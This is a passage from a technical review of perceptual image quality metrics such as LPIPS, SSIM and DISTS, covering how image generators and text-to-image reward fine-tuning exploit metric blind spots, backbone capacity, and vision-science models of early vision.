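They applied this to squared error and SSIM, using ten photographs with ten levels of added noise. Five people, one of them an author, compared the 200 resulting pairs. At medium and high noise levels, the five could distinguish images with equal squared error much more reliably than images with equal SSIM, so SSIM came out as the better metric. But some images had severe damage in a few places despite having the same SSIM score as their partner, and at high noise levels people disagreed about which image in an equal-SSIM pair was better.

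Finding two clearly different images with the same score proves that the metric has a flaw, but failing to find such a pair doesn't prove that it has none, because the search may have got stuck before reaching one. For the same reason, the good results for E-LPIPS show only that these particular searches did less damage.

Ding and colleagues add that images from such competitions can look too unnatural to have much practical importance. They regard their restoration networks as a more realistic version of the same test because the images come from attempts to solve real tasks.

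### Whether a generator finds the same flaws

Optimising a single image can adjust each pixel separately, but a generator uses the same weights for all its images, and each training step averages the gradient over a batch. A weight change that exploits a flaw in the metric specific to one photograph does little for the others, so its effect tends to cancel out. If the same change exploits a flaw across many images, for example by adding ripples beside edges, its effect accumulates. A generator is therefore likely to find simple, systematic flaws and miss many of the fragile ones.

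Most of the evidence fits this expectation. LPIPS fails both searches badly, yet it was one of the two best losses for restoration. Kettunen and colleagues also trained networks with about ten million weights to remove noise and to enlarge images fourfold. E-LPIPS consistently gave better results than LPIPS, but the differences weren't large, even though the condition number of E-LPIPS is more than 4,000 times smaller. The clearest difference was that LPIPS, unlike E-LPIPS, sometimes led to strange solutions with particular network designs, such as those using transposed convolutions (layers that spread each value over several output pixels).

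Training can also expose flaws that don't appear when optimising a single image. DISTS passed the recovery test, but when Zhang and colleagues built metrics with the DISTS formula for their 2025 comparison of optimisation and assessment, networks trained on the VGG version produced checkerboard patterns. The recovery test adjusts pixels directly, so it can reach distance zero, where an injective metric guarantees the right image. A network that enlarges images, like a VAE's decoder, lacks the information to reach zero. Its output is one of many possible imperfect images, and being injective doesn't ensure that the metric ranks those correctly.

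### Image reward models in 2025 and 2026

Text-to-image generators now provide many more examples of training that exploits a metric's blind spots. Developers often fine-tune these generators with a reward model, which scores an image for a given prompt, usually by predicting human preferences. Training tries to raise this score rather than lower a distance to a reference image, so it favours images that the reward model overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the images don't improve.

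*GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with human viewers. The reward was how accurately a text-recognition program could read the words in an image, rather than a preference model's score. The researchers fine-tuned the generator FLUX.1 with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the scores of several images for each prompt, and with their own method, GDRO. Then 21 people chose the best of four images in each of 20 sets.

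| Generator | Text-reading score | Votes for best quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1 | 0.58 | 33.1% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier in training | 0.87 | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, later in training | 0.95 | 8.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 33.8% |

On text accuracy, 83% of votes between the fine-tuned generators were ties, so the rise in score from 0.87 to 0.95 brought little visible improvement. The recognition program reads slanted lettering poorly and scored one correct but slanted text at only 0.50. Flow-GRPO learned to make the words large and upright, which crowded out the rest of the picture. This works for any prompt, so a single set of weights can exploit the program's systematic flaw.

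Flow-GRPO and GDRO reached the same score with very different images, so the reward alone didn't determine the outcome. GDRO learns only from images that the original generator made before training began, and an extra term keeps the model likely to produce the best of them. This restricts the search to more ordinary pictures, which may be why GDRO did less damage. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GDRO doesn't completely prevent reward hacking.

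Rewards fitted to human preferences have similar problems. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that the score from HPSv2, a widely used preference model, kept rising while image quality collapsed around step 160 and colours became heavily over-saturated. This describes how the images looked, but *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) includes human ratings. People rated generators tuned directly on a later version, HPSv2.1, as less realistic than the original FLUX. A modified method in the same paper raised the share of images rated excellent for realism from 8.2% to 38.9%, so the training method mattered here too, as well as the reward.

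A possible cause is that many reward models are barely sensitive to certain kinds of damage. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the generator Janus-Pro with four different rewards: a preference model, an object detector, a model that checks whether the image fits the prompt, and a combination of the first two. All four versions produced distorted objects, duplicated limbs and merged figures. The researchers then assembled 202 pairs of images, one with such artefacts and one without, and counted how often each reward model scored the clean image higher, counting ties as half.

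| Model | Clean image scored higher |
|---|---|
| MANIQA | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 42% |
| DeQA | 51% |
| HPS | 53% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| ImageReward | 68% |

HPS, the preference model used in training, did barely better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues also used MANIQA and DeQA in 2025, as two of the four automatic scores for judging the output of their upscaling networks. Malformed limbs are different from checkerboard patterns, so this doesn't overturn their results, but it is another reason to include human viewers in such studies.

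Optimising a reward model can improve a generator. *Z-Reward* (2026) reports that scores for realism, aesthetics and fit to the prompt rose steadily, and that people preferred the fine-tuned generator in a blind comparison on 400 prompts. But more human data alone may not prevent reward hacking. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a preference model fitted to about 5 million pairs of votes on images from more than 100 generators. During fitting, its developers varied the images' brightness, contrast and saturation and added noise, to make the model less sensitive to such changes. They still combine the model with a separate penalty for the kinds of reward hacking they have observed.

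## Capacity: what more adjustable weights gain and cost

A metric's blind spots may come from the way it learns from human judgements. Czolbe and colleagues noticed that agreement on BAPPS rose with the number of fitted parameters, and suspected that LPIPS had adapted too closely to the judgements. Their argument has four steps:

1. A metric with more adjustable weights can fit the human judgements more closely.
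2. The judgements cover a limited and partly artificial set of distortions.
3. Some of the closer fit is therefore specific to those distortions, and the metric does worse on others.
4. A generator in training produces other distortions, so it can exploit the metric's mistakes there.

If this is right, fitting more of the same network's weights should raise its agreement with human judgements on the types of distortion in its training data and lower it on other types. The LPIPS paper tests this prediction.

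### Calibrated, retuned and trained from scratch

Zhang and colleagues fitted each of their three backbones to the human judgements in three ways. Calibration leaves the backbone frozen. Retuning starts from the pretrained backbone and adjusts all its weights. Training from scratch starts from random weights, so the network learns only from the human judgements, without object labels.

These methods fit very different numbers of weights. VGG's convolutional layers have nearly 15 million weights (58.9 megabytes at four bytes each), about 10,000 times as many as the 1,472 calibration weights. The training set has about 300,000 judgements, which is roughly 200 for each calibration weight but only one for every 49 weights of the full network.

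Each cell below gives the agreement score on familiar distortions, then the score on real algorithms, both as percentages.

| Weights fitted to the judgements | VGG | AlexNet | SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 / 62.6 | 76.8 / 65.0 | 78.0 / 64.0 |
| Calibration weights only | 79.4 / 64.1 | 78.7 / 65.3 | 79.8 / 65.1 |
| Whole network, retuned | 81.4 / 64.0 | 80.6 / 64.3 | 80.0 / 64.5 |
| Whole network, from scratch | 80.8 / 64.6 | 80.2 / 65.2 | 79.0 / 64.3 |

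Compared with calibration, retuning raised scores on familiar distortions by 2.0 points for VGG, 1.9 for AlexNet and 0.2 for SqueezeNet. On real algorithms, it lowered them by 0.1, 1.0 and 0.6 points respectively. The capacity argument predicts this pattern, but the losses are a point or less. Where judges split four to one, a one-point loss means the metric matches the minority's choice on about 17 more triplets per thousand. The smallest of the four real-algorithm tests has only 1,900 triplets, so differences of a few tenths may also be due to chance.

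Most of the gain was on hand-made distortions such as noise and blur. Retuning raised AlexNet's score on these from 73.9% to 77.7%, but its score on network-made distortions rose only from 83.4% to 83.5%. AlexNet also had the largest single drop, from 71.5% to 69.1% on super-resolution. These results suggest that some of the extra fit is specific to the training distortions.

The networks trained from scratch fit the argument less well. VGG trained this way scored higher than calibrated VGG on both kinds of test, even though all of its nearly 15 million weights were fitted to the judgements. AlexNet lost only 0.1 points on real algorithms, and SqueezeNet, the smallest of the three, lost the most. Zhang and colleagues present direct fitting as a negative result because it didn't transfer as well as they had hoped. But every retuned or newly trained network still beat squared distance on real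 algorithms by at least 3.7 points.

Losses this small don't easily explain why a VAE can't produce a readable digit. They could still be the cause, because training can push a generator toward the rare images that a metric misjudges. Training a generator with each variant would have tested the fourth step directly, but Zhang and colleagues didn't do this.

### Whether SqueezeNet is more flexible than VGG

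Czolbe and colleagues attribute LPIPS-Squeeze's better fit and worse images to its being more flexible than LPIPS-VGG. Whether it is more flexible depends on which weights one counts.

LPIPS takes features from seven layers when it uses SqueezeNet and from five when it uses VGG. Based on the layer widths in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.squeezenet*, LPIPS has 2,240 calibration weights with SqueezeNet, about 50% more than with VGG. But VGG's backbone is 21 times as large, and Zhang and colleagues say VGG has the higher capacity.

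The table below shows both counts, along with how many points each network gained on familiar distortions compared with its uncalibrated version.

| Backbone | Calibration weights | Backbone size (megabytes) | Gain from calibration | Gain from retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1,152 | 9.1 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| VGG | 1,472 | 58.9 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| SqueezeNet | 2,240 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Larger backbones gain more when all the weights can change, which is consistent with the first step of the argument. But when only the calibration weights can change, SqueezeNet gains the least even though it has the most of them. It was already 2.3 points ahead of VGG before calibration, which reduced the lead to 0.4 points. Its better fit therefore came from its pretrained features, not its extra calibration weights.

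A frozen backbone can't overfit the judgements, however large it is. It can still give the metric blind spots, but those come from the backbone's structure and its earlier training on photographs.

Calibration might also do harm by setting weights to zero. A channel with zero weight adds nothing to the distance or its gradient. In AlexNet's first layer, calibration kept only 13 of 64 channels, compared with 185 of 256 in the last. The discarded channels didn't help predict choices on BAPPS, but they might have detected artefacts that appear only when a generator minimises the metric. This is speculative, and the VAE experiment didn't use AlexNet.

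A direct test would be to train the same VAE with and without calibration. This would take little extra programming because the LPIPS software has a setting that gives every channel equal weight. The software's PyPI page, *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, describes AlexNet as the best choice for scoring images and VGG as closer to the traditional perceptual loss when used for training.

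Other evidence shows that having few fitted weights doesn't make a metric safe to minimise. A VGG-based metric with 13 fitted weights extrapolates badly, and hand-built formulas such as GMSD did badly as losses for restoration networks. DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, two recent pretrained networks not fitted to human similarity judgements, fail even more severely than LPIPS as the only loss.

### Recognition accuracy and agreement with people

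Capacity also affects how well the backbone learns its original task. Among networks similar to AlexNet, Zhang and colleagues found that those better at recognising objects tended to match human similarity judgements more closely (correlation 0.64). So one might expect newer, more accurate networks to make better metrics.

In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) trained 722 networks to name the objects in ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels to match the BAPPS patches. They then measured the networks' agreement scores without any calibration. As recognition accuracy increased, agreement first rose and then fell.

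Among ResNets, a network family that comes in many depths, a six-layer version scored 69.1% for agreement with human judgements and a 200-layer version scored 67.6%. Networks with fewer than six layers did worse at both recognition and agreement. Past the peak in agreement, the correlation between recognition accuracy and agreement was −0.84. The pattern held separately for the familiar distortions and the outputs of real algorithms in BAPPS.

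Overfitting to human judgements can't explain this decline, because the networks weren't trained on any. The number of weights doesn't fully explain it either. The 200-layer ResNet scored 69.5% when training stopped after a few passes through the photographs, 1.9 points higher than after full training. It had the same number of weights both times, so the later training must have lowered the score. ResNets matched human judgements best when they classified only 15 to 25% of the photographs correctly.

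Stopping the six-layer ResNet's training early and averaging its features over the whole patch before comparing them raised its score to 70.2%. Without using any human judgements, it matched the best score in the LPIPS paper, from an AlexNet with about two million weights trained from scratch on those judgements. Calibrating the features narrowed the gap between the six-layer and 200-layer ResNets from 1.5 points to 0.8.

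Kumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the decline, but its cause remains unknown. One explanation was that better classifiers ignore distortions because these don't change what an object is. To check this, they took triplets on which all the judges agreed and measured how much larger each network's distance was for the rejected patch than for the chosen one. Networks with a larger difference didn't agree better with people. Training on fewer kinds of object narrowed the gap between the two ResNets but left the smaller one ahead.

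*Analysis of Deep Image Quality Models* (2023) similarly reports that AlexNet and VGG predicted the TID2013 quality ratings better than three newer networks with higher recognition accuracy. The paper suggests avoiding skip connections, which pass a layer's input around it and add it back to the output. Kumar and colleagues had already removed these connections from their ResNets, and the small and early-stopped networks still scored highest. Since they changed only the connections, their experiment is better evidence of their effect than a comparison of five networks that differ in many ways.

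The pattern also appears in vision transformers, which split an image into patches and compare each patch with all the others. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) found that larger transformers predicted the TID2013 ratings less well. Training on 13 million different photographs instead of 1.3 million made little difference when the total number of viewings stayed the same. Showing each photograph more often lowered agreement with the ratings, and so did stronger regularisation. So regularising a backbone to improve object recognition doesn't make it a better perceptual metric, although regularising the metric itself may have a different effect.

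Bigger networks aren't worse on every test. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human...* (2025) compares large pretrained networks with people on simple patterns that vision scientists use to study contrast. A network's similarity to people appeared unrelated to its complexity or its performance on harder visual tasks. DINOv2 networks matched people best, even though DINOv2 is one of the backbones that fail when used as the only training loss.

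*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* makes the most controlled comparison. It keeps the architecture, size and training data fixed, and varies only the balance between training networks to name objects and training them to learn which images are likely. Agreement with human judgements on BAPPS was highest for a mixture of the two, with a weight of 0.6 on learning which images are likely. Networks with equal capacity can therefore differ in agreement because of what they were trained to do.

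### The amount and variety of judgements

The capacity argument also assumes that the judgements cover too few distortions. More judgements of the same kind would probably add little. Retuned VGG scored 81.4% on familiar distortions, close to the human score of 82.6%, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that their training set was nearly large enough for those distortions. They didn't test whether more distortion types would improve transfer.

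*Deep Neural Networks for No-Reference and Full-Reference Image Quality Assessment* (2016) compares models that predict quality ratings after training on either LIVE, a dataset with five types of distortion, or TID2013, which has 24. When tested on a third dataset, the deep networks could make use of TID2013's larger and more varied training set, while three older methods did worse after training on TID2013 than on LIVE.

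This suggests that a flexible model can benefit from varied data where a simpler one can't, so high capacity may be a disadvantage only when the data lack variety. But BRISQUE, another older method, also benefited. TID2013 has far more distorted images than LIVE, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of having more images.

Simple models can also fail on distortions missing from their training data. *Curiously Effective Features for Image Quality Prediction* (2021) tests quality predictors that compare an image with a fixed set of small patterns, some of them random noise. When the predictors were trained on LIVE and tested on TID2013, their correlation with human ratings fell sharply overall but remained fairly strong on most of the distortion types that LIVE also contains.

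A fair test of transfer needs distortions that are new to the metric. The test set in *PieAPP* (2018) has 31 types of distortion and 40 reference images, none of which appear in the training data. Many earlier datasets had too few distortion types to hold any back for testing.

Fitting a metric to a narrow task can hurt its performance more when the task itself changes. *Towards Unified Benchmark and Models for Multi-Modal Perceptual Metrics* (2024) combines 25 datasets covering seven kinds of similarity task, some involving text as well as images. DreamSim and several other specialised metrics did worse than CLIP on tasks outside their training. Fitting DreamSim had changed under 1% of its parameters, so performance on other tasks can drop even when only a small share of a network changes.

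Models fitted to several of these tasks at once still had trouble with new ones. But a broader range of judgements can help, as the million judgements about particular aspects of images helped Qwen3-VL-Embedding.

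## Inductive bias: recognition features against models of early vision

Networks of equal size match human vision more or less closely depending on what they learned to do, so capacity alone can't explain the match. Czolbe and colleagues partly blame the poor VAE images on object-recognition training, which teaches a network to ignore noise, blur and small shifts. Calibration on human judgements can change the weight of each feature, but it can't make a frozen feature respond to something it ignores.

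### Conflicting reports on noise and blur

Czolbe and colleagues support this with individual BAPPS triplets. On a patch showing a line of trees, LPIPS underweighted added noise even after calibration, and they report the same for blur. LPIPS did well on a patch showing a biker, where matching the content mattered more. Watson-DFT responded more strongly than LPIPS to noise, blur and large shifts. These examples show that the error occurs but not how common it is, because Czolbe and colleagues picked them.

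The LPIPS paper seems to contradict them on blur. Zhang and colleagues compared SSIM with the features of BiGAN, a network that learned, without object labels, to generate images and to recover the codes that produced them. Image pairs with a large distance under BiGAN's features but a small one under SSIM generally contained some blur, so deep features appeared more sensitive to it. The two papers are closer on noise, since BiGAN's features gave a smaller distance than SSIM did for correlated noise, in which neighbouring pixels vary together.

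Both findings on blur can be true, because a metric can penalise blur more than SSIM does but less than people do. BiGAN also was not trained to classify objects, so it may lack an invariance that VGG has. These distances have no fixed scale, so a metric can underrate blur only relative to some other distortion. LPIPS might underrate it relative to a small shift and overrate it relative to the blocky edges in Fusconi and colleagues' enlarged images.

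A matching experiment could settle the question. People would adjust the blur until it looked as bad as a fixed amount of noise, and researchers would compare that setting with the one at which each metric gives the blur and the noise equal distances. Repeating this for one backbone before and after calibration would show how much calibration reduces the invariance. Neither paper ran this experiment, but an earlier study used a related method.

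### The most and least visible changes to an image

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, computed which changes to a photograph a model predicts will be most and least visible, then measured how well people could see them. A model that has learned only familiar distortions is likely to fail this test, because nobody chose the changes in advance.

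Suppose a model turns an image $x$ into a list of responses $f(x)$, each with the same amount of random noise. A small change to the image is detectable if it moves the responses far enough to stand out from that noise. The Fisher information matrix describes how far they move:

$$J(x)=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} .$$

Here $\partial f/\partial x$ lists how much each response changes when each pixel changes. For a small change $v$, the responses move by a squared distance of $v^\top J v$. If a pattern $u$ of length 1 is an eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the smallest detectable amount of that pattern is at least

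$$T(u)=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\lambda}} ,$$

where $\beta$ depends on the noise and the viewing conditions. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the most visible change of a given size, and the one with the smallest eigenvalue is the least visible. Berardino and colleagues call these two patterns eigen-distortions. For a metric that squares and adds the differences in response, $J$ is half the Hessian used to measure the curvature of LPIPS.

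The toy metric $a^2+0.0001\,b^2$ has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.0001, so it predicts that a change in $b$ must be 100 times as large as a change in $a$ for people to notice it. People in that example are equally sensitive to both, so the test would reveal the error.

For a greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels, $J$ has more than four billion entries, but one can multiply an image by $J$ without storing the matrix. Berardino and colleagues start with random noise, then repeatedly multiply by $J$ and rescale until only the most visible pattern remains. They find the least visible pattern by repeating the process with the largest eigenvalue subtracted from the diagonal of $J$.

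Observers then saw a photograph and a distorted copy for one second each, in random order, and said which looked more distorted. Over 120 trials, the strength of the distortion varied until the researchers could estimate the level at which the observer was right 75% of the time. A model's score is the average of

$$\ln\frac{T_{\text{least}}}{T_{\text{most}}}$$

over observers and photographs, where both thresholds are the human ones. A score of 0 means that people see the two patterns equally well, so the model's prediction is worthless. A score of 2 means that they need about 7.4 times as much of the supposedly less visible pattern.

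### Early and late layers of VGG

Berardino and colleagues first tested six depths of VGG with ten observers and six photographs. The early layers predicted human sensitivity better than the later ones. With increasing depth, the changes predicted to be most visible became easier for people to see, as they should, but the changes predicted to be least visible generally did too. The deep layers barely respond to some changes that people notice readily.

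This is more direct evidence of harmful invariance than the selected triplets, but it doesn't prove that training for object recognition causes the invariance. Berardino and colleagues also consider the network's structure as a possible cause. The deepest layer they tested has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, so some changes to the image must be lost whatever the network has learned. Testing the same architecture after a different kind of training would help separate the two possible causes.

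The finding also makes it more worrying that calibrating LPIPS with AlexNet discarded most of the first layer's channels but kept most of the last layer's. However, the remaining early channels could still have large weights.

### Three models with similar scores on ratings

Berardino and colleagues next fitted three kinds of model to TID2008, a collection of human quality ratings for 1,700 distorted images. One was an ordinary network with four layers of filters that had not been trained to recognize objects. Another added up squared differences in VGG's features, with one fitted weight for each of its 13 convolutional layers.

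The third, called On-Off, imitates the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that passes signals from the eye to the cortex. It has two channels, one for spots brighter than their surroundings and one for darker spots. Each channel subtracts a wide blur of the image from a narrow one. It then applies two stages of gain control, which divide each response by the average activity around it, first to adjust for local brightness and then for local contrast. Each of these three steps has two parameters, so the two channels have 12 in total.

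A simple form of contrast gain control is

$$r=\frac{z}{1+\bar{z}} ,$$

where $z$ is the filter's output and $\bar{z}$ is the average size of the outputs nearby. Suppose an artefact adds 0.1 to $z$ without much affecting $\bar{z}$. On a plain wall, where $\bar{z}$ is close to 0, the response changes by about 0.1. In grass, where $\bar{z}$ might be 9, it changes by only 0.01. Contrast masking in Watson's model has a similar effect.

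The table includes three reduced versions of On-Off. The last column summarises how well each model's eigen-distortions matched the thresholds of 19 observers.

| Model | Fitted parameters | Correlation with held-out ratings | Match to observers' thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary four-layer network | 436,908 | 0.86 | Worse than early VGG layers |
| VGG with fitted layer weights | 13 | 0.84 | Worse than early VGG layers |
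| On-Off | 12 | 0.82 | Much better than either network |
| One channel, both gain controls | 6 | 0.83 | Better than either network |
| One channel, brightness gain control only | 4 | 0.74 | Better than either network |
| One channel, no gain control | 2 | 0.66 | Weakest of the four vision models |

The first three models predicted held-out ratings about equally well, so an ordinary test would have given no reason to prefer On-Off, but the eigen-distortions clearly separated the three. Gain control accounts for much of the difference, since all three versions that include it also beat every individual layer of VGG.

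The version with only brightness gain control predicted ratings much less well than the two networks (0.74 against 0.84 and 0.86), but it did better on changes unlike those used for fitting. It resembles Watson-DFT in this respect.

The difference between 12 and 13 fitted parameters is too small to explain why On-Off did better than VGG. VGG's backbone is far larger than On-Off, but its weights were frozen, so they can't have overfitted the ratings. The remaining differences are the models' structure and their training before they were fitted to the ratings. Berardino and colleagues conclude that building knowledge of early vision into a model restricts it in a way that helps it generalize.

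The ordinary network also failed, even though it never learned to name objects, which complicates the case against recognition training. It might have overfitted, since it had more than 250 weights for every rated image, or its structure might be a poor match for human vision. Replacing a recognition backbone with a network trained only on human ratings therefore wouldn't necessarily help.

The experiment supports the claim that calibration can't fully correct recognition features. VGG with fitted layer weights did somewhat worse than early VGG layers alone with no fitting. The result may not fully apply to LPIPS, which fits a weight to every channel rather than every layer and so can adjust the features more finely.

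### From near-threshold changes to generators

The test used only six photographs and two distortions per model and photograph. It also measured changes that people could barely see, whereas a half-trained generator makes large, obvious errors. Berardino and colleagues didn't train a generator with any of these models. Gain control alone doesn't make a good loss, since NLPD also has it and was a worse loss than LPIPS in most of Ding and colleagues' restoration tasks.

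Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, made such comparisons cheaper. Eigen-distortions require two new patterns for every model, and people can only judge so many images. Feather and colleagues instead look for one pair of patterns, $u$ and $v$, on which a whole set of models disagrees as much as possible. With $d_n(u)=\sqrt{u^\top J_n u}$ as the sensitivity of model $n$ to $u$, they maximise the variance across models of

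$$\ln\frac{d_n(u)}{d_n(v)} .$$

Feather and colleagues applied this to On-Off and its three reduced versions. For each model, they scaled the two patterns so that it predicted equal visibility, then judged the actual visibility by eye, without measuring thresholds. Both patterns were visible when scaled for On-Off, but when they were scaled for either of the single-channel versions with gain control, one stood out and the other was invisible. This fits the earlier finding that On-Off is the best of the four models. But both patterns were also visible when scaled for the version without gain control, which had been the weakest. One pair of patterns isn't enough to rank the models.

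Their method revealed more about recognition networks. Across 100 photographs, AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured areas, and ResNet50 to changes in smooth ones. Training both networks on images with altered textures, so that they relied more on shape, did not remove this difference. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny changes designed to fool it, had a much larger effect. Most layers of the adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to smooth changes in colour and shading, while most layers of the standard ones were more sensitive to a pattern that looked like unstructured noise.

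Recognition networks may respond weakly to ordinary random noise but very strongly to particular noise-like patterns. Both the architecture and the training affect which patterns produce the strong response.

### Recognition features on vision-science tests

Simple test patterns show more precisely which parts of early vision the learned metrics reproduce. Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, tested 34 metrics on small striped patterns of varying contrast. One test used a plain background, and two others placed the pattern on top of stripes or noise, which make it harder for people to see. The scores below are correlations between a metric's output and the pattern's contrast as a multiple of the human threshold, so 1 would be ideal.

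| Metric | Plain background | Over stripes | Over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (as PSNR) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| NLPD | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| LPIPS, VGG | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| DISTS | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| HDR-VDP-3 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

LPIPS reproduces masking well, although nobody trained it on masking data. When the test patterns were shown over noise, the VGG version did as well as HDR-VDP-3, which explicitly models early vision. When they were shown on a plain background, both versions of LPIPS did worse than squared error. This weakness may be related to the leftover noise that Ding and colleagues saw in smooth areas after training denoising networks on LPIPS and DISTS, though the test patterns are much simpler than that noise.

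NLPD scored below LPIPS on both masking tests despite its gain control. A metric's design therefore doesn't guarantee that it resembles the visual system, so the resemblance has to be measured.

None of the 34 metrics tested reproduced contrast constancy. When stripes are faint, people are much more sensitive to some widths than others, but at high contrast, wide and narrow stripes look about equally strong. Metrics that weight errors by sensitivity at the detection threshold tend to keep those weights for strong patterns too. Watson-DFT wasn't tested, but it is also based on detection thresholds, so it could misjudge the large errors that a generator makes early in training.

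Larger pretrained networks show similarly mixed results. In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human...*, some versions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP matched human masking at least as well as a metric designed to model vision, but none of the networks matched human sensitivity to faint patterns. This is possibly because photographs are full of overlapping textures but rarely contain barely visible patterns on plain backgrounds. Training on photographs can therefore teach a network part of what researchers build into models of early vision.

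These human-like properties also vary between channels within a single layer. In *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?*, Tariq, Tursun and colleagues showed striped patterns to several recognition networks. They scored each channel on how strongly its response changed with stripe width where human sensitivity is high, and on how much it preferred particular orientations. The highest-scoring channels predicted human ratings and BAPPS judgements better than the lowest-scoring ones, and a small selection could do better than the whole layer. They also report that a loss built from selected channels improved image enlargement. A recognition backbone may therefore be a usable starting point if one chooses its channels for their resemblance to early vision.

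### Small metrics built from vision science

Another approach is to design the network around the visual system from the start. *PerceptNet* (2019) describes a network whose layers follow the stages of human vision. It performs about as well as comparable deep metrics with far fewer parameters.

Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2024), in *Parametric PerceptNet*, restricted this design further by replacing freely adjustable filters with formulas from vision science. Fitting could then change a filter's width or orientation but could not produce an arbitrary pattern. They fitted the models to TID2008 and tested them on KADID, which has different photographs and distortions.

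| Model | Fitted parameters | Correlation on TID2008 | Correlation on KADID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filters | 7,598,852 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Vision formulas, everything fitted | 1,062 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Vision formulas, only the final scaling fitted | 128 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Vision formulas, nothing fitted | 0 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| LPIPS (fitted to BAPPS) | 1,472 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The formulas cut the number of parameters by a factor of about 7,000 and improved the result on new images. Even before fitting, when 500 random settings of each design were compared, those with the vision formulas tended to agree better with human ratings. Filters that imitate the striped receptive fields of the visual cortex improved the fit, but filters that imitate the earlier centre-surround cells made it worse.

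Fitting also moved the parameters away from the biologically plausible values they started with. A channel meant to compare red with green, for example, ended up subtracting both green and blue from red. The version that kept its human-like values scored only 0.71 on KADID, about the same as LPIPS. The restricted form of the filters seems to have mattered more for extrapolation than human-like values did. Vila-Tomás and colleagues argue that correlation with ratings is therefore not enough to train or evaluate a model of vision.

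These studies test prediction, but there is also some evidence from training. In *Data is Overrated*, Namgyal, Hepburn and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders only on random noise, then tested how well they reconstructed spectrograms of music, which show how its frequencies change over time. The average squared error on the music was 0.032 for the network trained on squared error, 0.023 for the one trained on MS-SSIM and 0.011 for the one trained on NLPD, even though the last two were not trained to minimise squared error.

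When the training data were real music, the order reversed, with the network trained on squared error reaching 0.003 and the one trained on NLPD reaching 0.009. This is the expected pattern for a useful inductive bias, which matters most where the data provide no guidance. The experiment used sound and included no loss based on recognition features, so it supports the general idea behind Watson-DFT but does not test it against LPIPS.

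### What image generators learn about naturalness

Image generators have a different inductive bias because they have to learn which images are likely. Many current generators train by adding noise to an image and predicting how to remove it. Their loss is the average prediction error, which tends to be lower for images that fit what the generator has learned. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) tested whether these losses match human ratings of how natural an image looks.

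He compared each original image with a version that rearranged its contents. In photographs of faces, he flipped the eyes and mouth, which looks grotesque in an upright face but is hard to notice when the whole face is upside down. In computer-made scenes, he altered shadows, reflections or the direction of light. For each of 25 image and video generators, he measured the change in loss,

$$u=L(x_{\text{modified}})-L(x_{\text{original}}) ,$$

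and compared it with the drop in human naturalness ratings.

| Measure | Correlation, faces | Correlation, scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Best generator | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Median of all 25 generators | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Median of the five best vision encoders | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Median of five image metrics, including LPIPS and DISTS | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The comparison puts the image metrics at a disadvantage because they measure how much an image has changed, not whether the change made it less natural. But it does identify an effect they don't capture. A generator's loss and human ratings both rose sharply when features were flipped in an upright face, and much less when the face was upside down.

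The method works only for such pairs. The loss for a single image depends heavily on the scene's complexity, and its median correlation with human ratings ranged from −0.20 to 0.24. Removing a shadow could lower the loss while making the scene less natural. On CSIQ, a standard collection of distorted photographs, the losses also failed to track human quality judgements across distortion types. Learning to generate images therefore teaches a network useful regularities in faces and lighting, but its loss isn't a general measure of visible damage.

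In all 25 generators, the loss was most sensitive to altered lighting at lower levels of added noise than those at which it agreed best with human ratings. Anyone turning such a loss into a perceptual metric would therefore have to choose the noise level by agreement with those ratings rather than by sensitivity.

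## Regularisation: what makes a learned metric usable as a loss

A better backbone changes which kinds of damage a metric fails to detect, but every metric still misses some. Engineers therefore usually add other restrictions to the training, so that the generator benefits less from exploiting these gaps. Czolbe and colleagues trained their VAEs on LPIPS without such restrictions, and they named this as one possible cause of the poor images. The most direct test of that idea dates from October 2026.

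### The pixel term

The usual remedy is to add a squared pixel difference, with some weight $\mu$, to the perceptual distance $d$:

$$L(x,\hat{x})=d(x,\hat{x})+\mu\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 .$$

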